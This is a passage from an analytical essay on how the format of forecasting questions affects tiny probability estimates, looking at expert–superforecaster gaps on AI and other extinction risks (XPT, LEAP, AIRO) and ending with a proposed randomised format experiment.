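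Nobody can score the second question for 50 years. Researchers can shorten the wait by using old forecasts. *Long range subjective probability*, a study by Tetlock and colleagues, used questions that Tetlock had put to experts in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Such changes are rare but have known precedents, so they fall between lightning and extinction. Even these questions could not all be resolved until 2022.

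Simulated worlds are a quicker way to test forecasters. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, replay it from that point as many times as they like, and count how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing in the saved game and see how the frequencies change. FRI wants to learn how well AI models forecast the effects of such changes, but the same set-up could test people or models on rare outcomes.

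Repeated play still needs large samples, though collecting them takes computing time rather than years of waiting. To measure a 0.1% probability to within about 10% of its value, a researcher needs roughly 100 occurrences, which takes about 100,000 games. A one-in-a-million outcome would require 100 million. Simpler games with dice or cards avoid this problem because researchers can calculate the exact odds, but they are much less like the real world. Alexander accepts that forecasting real events is harder than forecasting Civilization.

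### Checking for contradictions

According to Morris, FRI also planned to test whether top forecasters' small probabilities are logically consistent. This doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. A forecaster is inconsistent if they rate extinction by 2050 as less likely than extinction by 2030, or extinction by AI as more likely than extinction from all causes. A commenter on Morris's post proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% for natural pandemics would be told that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to nature, and could then change either number.

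Checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other can reveal a misplaced decimal point or a careless number, but not an error that multiplies every answer by the same factor. If someone's probabilities of extinction from AI, nuclear war and pandemics are all 100 times too high, and so is their total, the answers will still be consistent.

Experiments with language models show that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, studied a forecasting system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which often gave contradictory forecasts when it answered related questions separately. They generated sets of related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and tried several ways of reconciling the answers. One language model with no special training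 removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse than that of the original forecasts. Their own method, which trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, improved the Brier score by 9.3% but left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistency.

Researchers using such checks on tiny probabilities should measure contradictions as ratios. Yuan and colleagues measured them as differences, which is reasonable for elections. By that measure, someone who gives 0.01% to a broad event and 0.1% to a narrower one is only 0.09 percentage points from being consistent, yet at least one answer must be wrong by a factor of three or more.

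### The search for a better format

In 2024 Karger told 80,000 Hours about a large FRI experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. He said some ways of asking were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but he didn't say which. He also warned that the result might not hold up, since the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people. The team planned follow-up experiments to test whether reference events make people more accurate or anchor them to worse answers. By December 2026 there was no sign of published results from the programme, so Karger's remark is only weak evidence that a better format exists.

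Reference events are the most thoroughly tested of the proposed formats. Answers in FRI's public survey were far lower when reference events were included, and in the risk-ladder experiments comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare hazards. Their known fault is that people may take their answer from the list, as several did when they chose the lowest number on FRI's shortened version. The higher-or-lower questions that FRI was considering in 2023 can show only which two comparisons a belief falls between. If the list contains nothing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 300,000, a belief in that range is uncertain by a factor of 300.

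The commenter on Morris's post also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. People would say whether a risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know how often lightning kills people. No published study seems to have tested this method on extinction questions, but the studies of clinicians suggest a weakness, since the clinicians appeared to treat a list of options as positions on a rating scale. With six bands running down to 1 in 10 million, someone who picks the middle of the list ends up near 1 in 10,000, but if the list stops at 1 in 100,000, they end up near 1 in 1,000.

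Another proposal is to break an unlikely event into conditional steps, each fairly likely given the ones before it, and multiply their probabilities, so that nobody has to judge a tiny probability directly. In a related FRI study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts for simplified networks of linked questions about AI risk. Their aim was to find informative questions, and the study doesn't show that multiplying steps gives better small probabilities. Modest errors in the steps multiply into large ones, and the product covers only the route that the forecaster thought of. If there are five equally likely routes to a disaster and the forecaster describes one, the estimate will be five times too low even if the probability of every step is right.

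Death records would allow a direct test of this method. One group could give a single estimate of the chance of dying from a sting, while another separately estimated the chances of being stung, of reacting badly and of dying from the reaction. Researchers could compare both groups' answers with the recorded rate of 1 in 50,000.

Even specialists have had trouble using older elicitation formats for rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that needed many probabilities from doctors who treat oesophageal cancer. The doctors found it demanding or impossible to picture a hundred patients with a certain combination of characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The project also tried lotteries, in which a person compares a bet on the event with a bet at known odds. The doctors often found these hard to imagine because the situations were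 rare or unethical. When they marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks to look nice.

### How low forecasts have turned out

Forecasting platforms have resolved enough questions for researchers to check calibration, meaning whether events given a 5% chance, for example, happen about 5% of the time. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported on a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Events happened about as often as forecast, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. The news report gives no separate figures for forecasts below 5%.

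Good calibration below 5% would be little evidence of good calibration at 0.1%. If 1,000 independent forecasts included 900 at 4% and 100 at 0.1%, and all were well calibrated, about 36 of the events should happen. If the 0.1% forecasts were ten times too low, the expected number would be 37. Chance alone typically moves the total by about six, so a researcher could not detect the error from the total. They would have to examine the 0.1% forecasts separately, and would need several hundred of them.

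Jeffrey Friedman's work showed that rounding superforecasters' estimates loses information. He told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. This is encouraging for the low end of the scale as a whole, but the equal bands he used for rounding were too wide to separate 1% from 0.1%.

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the short-run XPT questions. On one of them, experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI achieved that result, which favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1, but about 20 questions with the same pair of forecasts on which the event didn't happen would cancel that out. Well-calibrated forecasters should also expect about one in 43 of the events they give a 2.3% chance to happen,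 and people remember those events better than the ones that don't happen.

Alexander writes of another such surprise about AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did so within months. He says that such forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. If so, these misses share a cause, so they aren't independent evidence against low forecasts in general. They are better evidence that forecasters underestimate progress in AI capabilities. They don't show whether the same people's extinction forecasts are too low, because extinction also depends on what capable systems would do and how people would respond.

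### Forecasts from language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing catastrophe forecasts made entirely by language models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). AIRO uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the forecasts run weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and gives probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO then takes the median.

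AIRO's main questions are about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population, so its numbers aren't comparable with the XPT's extinction forecasts. The table shows AIRO's numbers beside the answers that FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave to similar questions in May and June 2026.

| Period | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, LEAP experts |
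|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The figures pass the simplest checks for contradictions, since they rise with time and AI never exceeds the total. But subtracting the AI column from the total leaves a risk from all other catastrophes of roughly 0.03% in the first 12 months and 0.63% by the end of 2030. This implies that the yearly risk from other causes rises sixfold after the first year, to about 0.18% for the next three years or so, then falls to about 0.09% after 2030. Medians don't subtract exactly, and a pandemic that starts late in the first year may not kill a tenth of humanity before the year ends. Still, it is hard to see why nuclear war and disease should become so much more dangerous after September 2027, and the 12-month figure may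 be low because the models treat a short period as safe.

FRI cites its own benchmark, ForecastBench, as evidence that the models forecast well, because an AI model reached parity with superforecasters there in July 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. The result is impressive for ordinary questions, but it is little evidence of accuracy on probabilities like 0.01%. The GPT-5.1 system that Yuan and colleagues tested on ForecastBench questions had an average Brier score of about 0.15. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.00008 to the expected score on a question, some 1,900 times less than that average, so a model could make this mistake every time and still match the superforecasters.

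AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for March 2027, the ensemble's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. According to Alexander, FRI found about a year before his article that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models still lagged behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

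Agreement among models is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a question from the AI Impacts survey and invited them to use as many decimal places as they needed. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers who had answered the same question. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls.

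AIRO's models can't simply be copying FRI's experts, since their figure for AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts'. But the four models may all draw on the same published arguments and estimates, so they count for less than four independent forecasters. Their answers for 2050 also varied more than the median alone shows, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Language models would be convenient subjects for research on answer formats. A researcher can ask the same model the same question in percentages and in the 1-in-X format, using separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second. FRI couldn't do that with its public sample. But death records are a poor test of a model's judgement, because the tables are probably in its training data and it can look up the rest. Rare outcomes in newly generated games would be a fairer test. Some of AIRO's forecasts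 may also help, since it covers incidents as small as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, which should happen more often than the death of a tenth of humanity.

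## How much of the gap elicitation could account for

Nobody has yet put the XPT's questions to experts and superforecasters on two different forms, so the effect of elicitation on the gap has to be estimated from the tournament's own numbers. Each estimate needs an assumption about which answers the form distorts. If the form distorts only the step from catastrophe to extinction, where the probabilities are smallest, it can explain a factor of about 1.4 in the 7.9-fold gap on extinction by AI before 2100. Under other assumptions, it could explain most of that gap, or the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

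### How far into the tail the panels went

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.0001% from AI and 0.0004% from non-anthropogenic causes, and the AI experts' median from AI was 0.02%. So neither group as a whole treated 1%, or even 0.1%, as the lowest probability they could give.

Some members of each group may still have had a floor. A person's floor can also depend on the question, since someone may write 0.02% for a period of eight years and still feel that no risk over a century deserves less than 1%. Giving tiny percentages doesn't guarantee stable answers either. The public, also answering in percentages, gave a median of about 0.001% for extinction by AI before 2030, but the same people's median for 2100 fell 600,000-fold on FRI's second form.

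For extinction by AI before 2100, though, a 1% floor would have made the groups look more alike. Raising answers below 1% to 1% would leave the experts' median at 3% and could only increase the superforecasters' median, so the real gap would be larger than 7.9-fold.

Rounding down to zero could have widened the gap. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) counted seven zeros among 163 answers on extinction by AI before 2100, six of them from superforecasters. On nuclear weapons there were ten zeros among 161 answers, eight of them from superforecasters. Grilo supposes these people meant an astronomically low risk. Even if all six superforecasters who answered zero on AI believed the risk was well above their group's median of 0.38%, correcting their answers would move the median up by only six places in the group's 88 ranked answers.

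The forecasts also seem to cluster on round numbers. Grilo pooled all the participants and converted each forecast into a constant annual risk. Reversing that conversion and excluding zeros gives medians of 1% for AI, 0.1% for nuclear weapons and 0.005% for non-anthropogenic causes. The highest forecast for non-anthropogenic extinction is 50%, an answer people often give when they have no idea.

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% may be less exact than it looks. With 88 answers, the median is the average of the middle two, which could have been 0.25% and 0.5%, since those average 0.375%. If so, one more low answer would have moved the median to 0.25% and made the gap 12-fold, while one more high answer would have moved it to 0.5% and made the gap 6-fold.

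### Answers above and below one percent

People have more practice with probabilities of a few percent than with smaller ones, so the questions about catastrophe are a useful comparison. Nearly every path to extinction passes through a catastrophe. A forecaster's probability of extinction is therefore roughly their probability of catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. The gap splits up in the same way:

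extinction gap = catastrophe gap × (experts' chance of extinction given catastrophe ÷ superforecasters' chance)

Dividing the XPT's medians for 2100 gives these figures. The last column is the logarithm of the catastrophe gap divided by the logarithm of the extinction gap.

| Cause | Catastrophe gap | Extinction given catastrophe, experts | Extinction given catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction gap | Share already present for catastrophe |
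|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 25% | 18% | 7.9 | 84% |
| All causes | 2.2 | 30% | 11% | 6 | 45% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 6.9% | 1.9% | 7.4 | 35% |

The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of 5.6 for AI catastrophe, and that gap was only 1.4 times larger for AI extinction. From catastrophe to extinction, the gap grew by a factor of 2.7 for all causes together and 3.7 for nuclear weapons. If the form distorted only the step from catastrophe to extinction, elicitation could explain at most about a sixth of the AI extinction gap on a log scale, but more than half of the gaps for all causes and nuclear weapons.

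This split is rough at best. The groups may really disagree about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone. Someone convinced by the XPT teams' argument about remote populations should give a low chance of extinction even if they think a catastrophe is likely. Such beliefs could account for the whole factor of 2.7 for all causes. The form could also have hidden part of a larger disagreement about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

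The catastrophe answers may also be distorted, since the response scale changed the estimates of Slovic and Monahan's clinicians at probabilities well above 1%. The scale with more small options also widened the ratio between their estimates for a high-risk and a low-risk patient from about 4 to nearly 13, which is roughly equivalent to raising it to the power of 1.8. The same power would turn the XPT's gap of 7.9 into about 39. That is a long extrapolation, from answers between 15% and 63% to answers below 3%, but it shows how a percentage form could make a disagreement look too small.

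Dividing one median by another can also mislead. Suppose three people put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the probability of extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 1% respectively. The median for extinction (0.5%) is a quarter of the median for catastrophe (2%). But the three people's own estimates imply a 50%, 1% and 10% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the median of those is 10%. The 25% and 18% in the table may therefore not describe a typical member of either group.

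Other questions let us compare larger and smaller answers without changing the outcome from extinction to catastrophe. After the tournament, FRI asked some participants about human extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeded 115% of its previous peak. Hadshar reports the medians:

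| Extinction question | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By AI before 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| Before 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Before 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Before 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| Before 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

When the questions assume AGI or transformative AI, the superforecasters' answers reach 1%, and the gap for 2100 falls from a factor of 8.9 to 6 under the first assumption and 3 under the second. On a log scale, 82% and 50% of the gap remains. Larger probabilities may have made the groups' answers more comparable. But the assumptions also remove a disagreement about whether such AI will arrive in time, which should narrow the gap however people write their answers. The follow-up questions also didn't repeat the tournament's definition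 of extinction or restrict the cause to AI.

Superforecasters and experts can also differ widely on a question unrelated to mass death. XPT participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That ninefold gap is larger than the one on extinction by AI before 2100, so something other than the difficulty of imagining extinction must separate the groups. The superforecasters' 1% could still be a stock answer for "very unlikely".

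Among people chosen because they disagreed, the gap is also smaller when the outcome is more likely. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by AI was 167 times the sceptics'. FRI also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. A 32-fold gap is still large, even though neither median is below 1%.

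Combining the XPT's answers into a new quantity can produce a much larger gap than any of these. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the forecasts to estimate annual risks during a future "time of perils", to judge whether faster science is worth its dangers. The experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of death 18 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and an annual risk of extinction 143 times as high. The study found that the gap in mortality risk hardly matters for its conclusion, because both groups' estimates are too low to affect the return on science much. The gap in extinction risk could matter a great deal, and it depends on the answers that are hardest to elicit.

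The superforecasters' medians imply a 0.2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 ends in extinction, but a 1.9% chance for one by 2100. The experts' figures rise from 2% to 6.9%. A floor would have had the opposite effect, because it would have raised the smallest numbers, those for extinction by 2030. The log-odds curve does not explain the rise either, because at such small probabilities it changes one constant ratio into another. Forecasters may have expected larger arsenals later in the century, or noticed that a famine after a war in 2029 would have little time to kill everyone before the deadline. If they considered neither, their numbers for extinction by 2030 were too small to be consistent with their other answers.

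### Medians, means and zeros

Answers within the same group differed far more than the two groups' medians did. In Grilo's pooled data, the middle 90% of nonzero answers on extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Most of the AI experts' answers for 2100 were between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, while their answers for 2030 were spread over about ten orders of magnitude.

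With so much spread, the choice of average has a large effect. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean is the average taken on a log scale. Grilo calculated both for the pooled forecasts, leaving out zeros:

| Annual risk of extinction, 2023 to 2100 | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 0.029% | 0.165% | 0.014% |
| AI | 0.013% | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
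| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013% | 0.021% | 0.0009% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.00006% | 0.0084% | 0.00005% |

The mean for AI is 22 times the geometric mean, and for non-anthropogenic causes it is 179 times as high. These figures mix experts with superforecasters, so they don't give the gap under each average. An invented example shows what can happen to it. Suppose two panels of five have the XPT's medians for extinction by AI before 2100:

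- experts: 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%
- superforecasters: 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.38%, 1% and 20%

The gap is a factor of 7.9 between the medians, 3 between the arithmetic means (12.8% and 4.3%) and 29 between the geometric means (2.7% and 0.09%). The superforecaster with the lowest estimate might have written 0% instead, and an analyst would then have to decide how to handle the zero.

| Lowest superforecaster's answer | Gap, medians | Gap, arithmetic means | Gap, geometric means |
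|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001%, as written | 7.9 | 3.0 | 29 |
| 0%, kept | 7.9 | 3.0 | infinite |
| 0%, left out | 4.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 0%, replaced with 1 in 100 billion | 7.9 | 3.0 | 288 |

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Leaving it out removes the forecaster most confident that the risk is tiny, which raises the superforecasters' average under all three methods. Replacing it means choosing a number the forecaster never gave. Grilo left the zeros out, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive.

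In a panel as large as the XPT's, a few zeros affect the geometric mean less. With six zeros among 88 superforecasters, making the value substituted for zero ten times smaller lowers the mean by about 15%. Substituting 1 in 100 billion (the smallest nonzero answer on AI in Grilo's data) instead of one in a million would lower it by a factor of 2.2. If no AI expert had answered zero, the gap would grow by the same factor.

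The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on the largest answers. In the invented panels, changing every answer below 1% to 0%, or all of them to 1%, would leave the gap between the means at about 3, so errors in those answers barely affect it. But the gap would have risen to 5.6 if the most worried superforecaster had said 10% instead of 20%. The median doesn't depend on the answers at either end, but the superforecasters' middle answers are themselves below 1%, so errors in small answers can still affect it.

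The size of the gap is also uncertain because of chance in who took part. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on extinction from all causes was about twice the lower end. For the experts, the upper end was about three times the lower. If those errors were independent and symmetrical on a log scale, the 95% interval for the sixfold gap would run from roughly threefold to elevenfold. Another commenter suspected that the medians' intervals were narrow because forecasters had rounded their answers. Even so, the two groups' written answers would clearly differ, and chance could change the gap by about as much as a twofold format effect.

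### Other panels

Within the XPT, choosing different people changes the gap even though the form stays the same. Hadshar gives separate AI medians for the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' answers (16 superforecasters and five experts). The table compares the gaps.

| AI question | Gap, everyone | Gap, best predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 35 | 30 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
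| Catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 200 | 3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 37 | 40 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 7.9 | 2.7 |

The five experts' medians were 0.24% for extinction by 2100 and 3% for catastrophe, far below the 3% and 12% for all experts. People who handle numbers well may be less vulnerable to a misleading form, which would explain why these two subgroups are often closer. But experts who think like superforecasters also find them easier to predict, and superforecasters' own better scores came from predicting one another. They belong to a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. With only five experts, one different answer could also change several of these ratios.

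Recruitment may have affected the full panels too. One commenter on FRI's announcement argued that agreeing to spend months debating human extinction is a stranger choice for a working scientist than for someone who already enters forecasting tournaments. The experts who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI. If so, the two groups would really differ, but the gap between them would be a poor guide to the views of experts in general.

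LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) standing panel, recruits more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside superforecasters and the public. LEAP's 2026 question about AI catastrophe used the XPT's definition. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' median forecasts for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

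| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The LEAP experts' median probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are less than half those of the XPT's experts. If superforecasters still gave 2.13% for 2100, the experts' median would now be 2.3 times theirs instead of 5.6 times, a gap about half as large on a log scale. But superforecasters may well have changed their minds after four years of rapid AI progress. FRI's article doesn't give their median for AI catastrophe, so we can't yet tell from LEAP whether the XPT's gap has lasted.

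The article does compare the groups on likelier events. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. So superforecasters don't always give lower numbers than experts on harm from AI. They could have given lower answers in the XPT because they believe smaller disasters rarely grow into huge ones, or because they use small numbers differently than experts do.

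Ratios also grew as probabilities shrank in LEAP's scenarios. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplied the experts' median by 5 for 2100 but by 12.5 for 2030, when the probabilities were smallest. The same panel gave both sets of answers, so the larger ratio can't come from two groups using the form differently. The larger ratio makes sense, because AI that remained only an assistant until 2030 would have little chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then. Timing could also explain the XPT's 200-fold gap on extinction by AI before 2030, because people who expect powerful AI at different times will disagree most about the nearest date.

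FRI reported the LEAP medians in percentages, and a form must accept fractions of a percent to record an answer of 0.08%. FRI published no comparison with the 1-in-X format. It had earlier corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error about a question that asked people to predict others' answers. The error didn't involve small probabilities, but it shows that even the researchers can misread what a number on a form refers to.

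The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, would have been a good place to test the format. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Giving half of each group a 1-in-X form would have produced the first direct comparison of how the format affects experts' and generalists' answers.

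### A randomised test

The missing experiment would randomly assign experts and superforecasters to answer in percentages or in the 1-in-X format, with or without reference events. The format effect for each group is the factor by which its median falls when the format changes from percentages to 1-in-X. The part of the gap that is an artifact of the format is the experts' factor divided by the superforecasters' factor, or the difference between the two on a log scale.

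Here is an invented result for extinction by AI before 2100:

| Form | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, no reference events | 3% | 0.4% | 7.5 |
| 1-in-X, no reference events | 1 in 167 (0.6%) | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 3 |
| Percentages, reference events | 2% | 0.3% | 6.7 |
| 1-in-X, reference events | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 2 |

Without reference events, the new format lowers the experts' median by a factor of 5 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 2. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 (the artifact), from 7.5 to 3. On a log scale, 45% of the original gap depended on asking for percentages. With reference events on both forms, the artifact would be 3.3. A study that changed the format and the examples together, as FRI's public survey did, would find the gap falling from 7.5 to 2 but couldn't separate the effects of the two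 changes.

If both medians fell by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay at 7.5, and elicitation would explain none of the gap. The gap would widen if the superforecasters' median fell by a larger factor than the experts'.

The experiment would measure how much the gap depends on the response format, but not which format gives more accurate answers. To test accuracy, the same people would also need to estimate rare risks of known frequency, such as deaths from stings. If experts overstated those risks fivefold in percentages but were about right in the 1-in-X format, the smaller gap would deserve more trust, at least to the extent that accuracy on stings carries over to extinction.

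A percentage form can accept 0%, but no value of X makes "1 in X" equal zero, so people who think extinction is impossible would have to make up a large X. Both forms should offer a separate box marked "impossible", and the researchers should decide in advance how to treat the people who tick it.

The hardest practical problem is sample size. If answers on a log scale followed a normal distribution with the spread Grilo found for AI, their standard deviation would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude. With 80 people in each group, half using each format, the 95% margin of error for the artifact, calculated from averages on the log scale, would be a factor of about 12 in either direction. The experiment could therefore miss an artifact large enough to explain the whole 7.9-fold gap. Reducing the margin to a factor of 2 would take about 1,000 experts and 1,000 superforecasters.

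A smaller experiment could work if everyone answered on both forms, several weeks apart and in random order. Each person's general level of worry would then cancel out, leaving only the change between their two answers. If those changes had a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, 40 people in each group would reduce the margin of error to a factor of about 1.7. However, people might remember writing 3% and convert it to 1 in 33, which would make the format seem to have little effect. Researchers could check for this by comparing the first answers of people who started with different forms, but with so few people they would detect only a very large effect.
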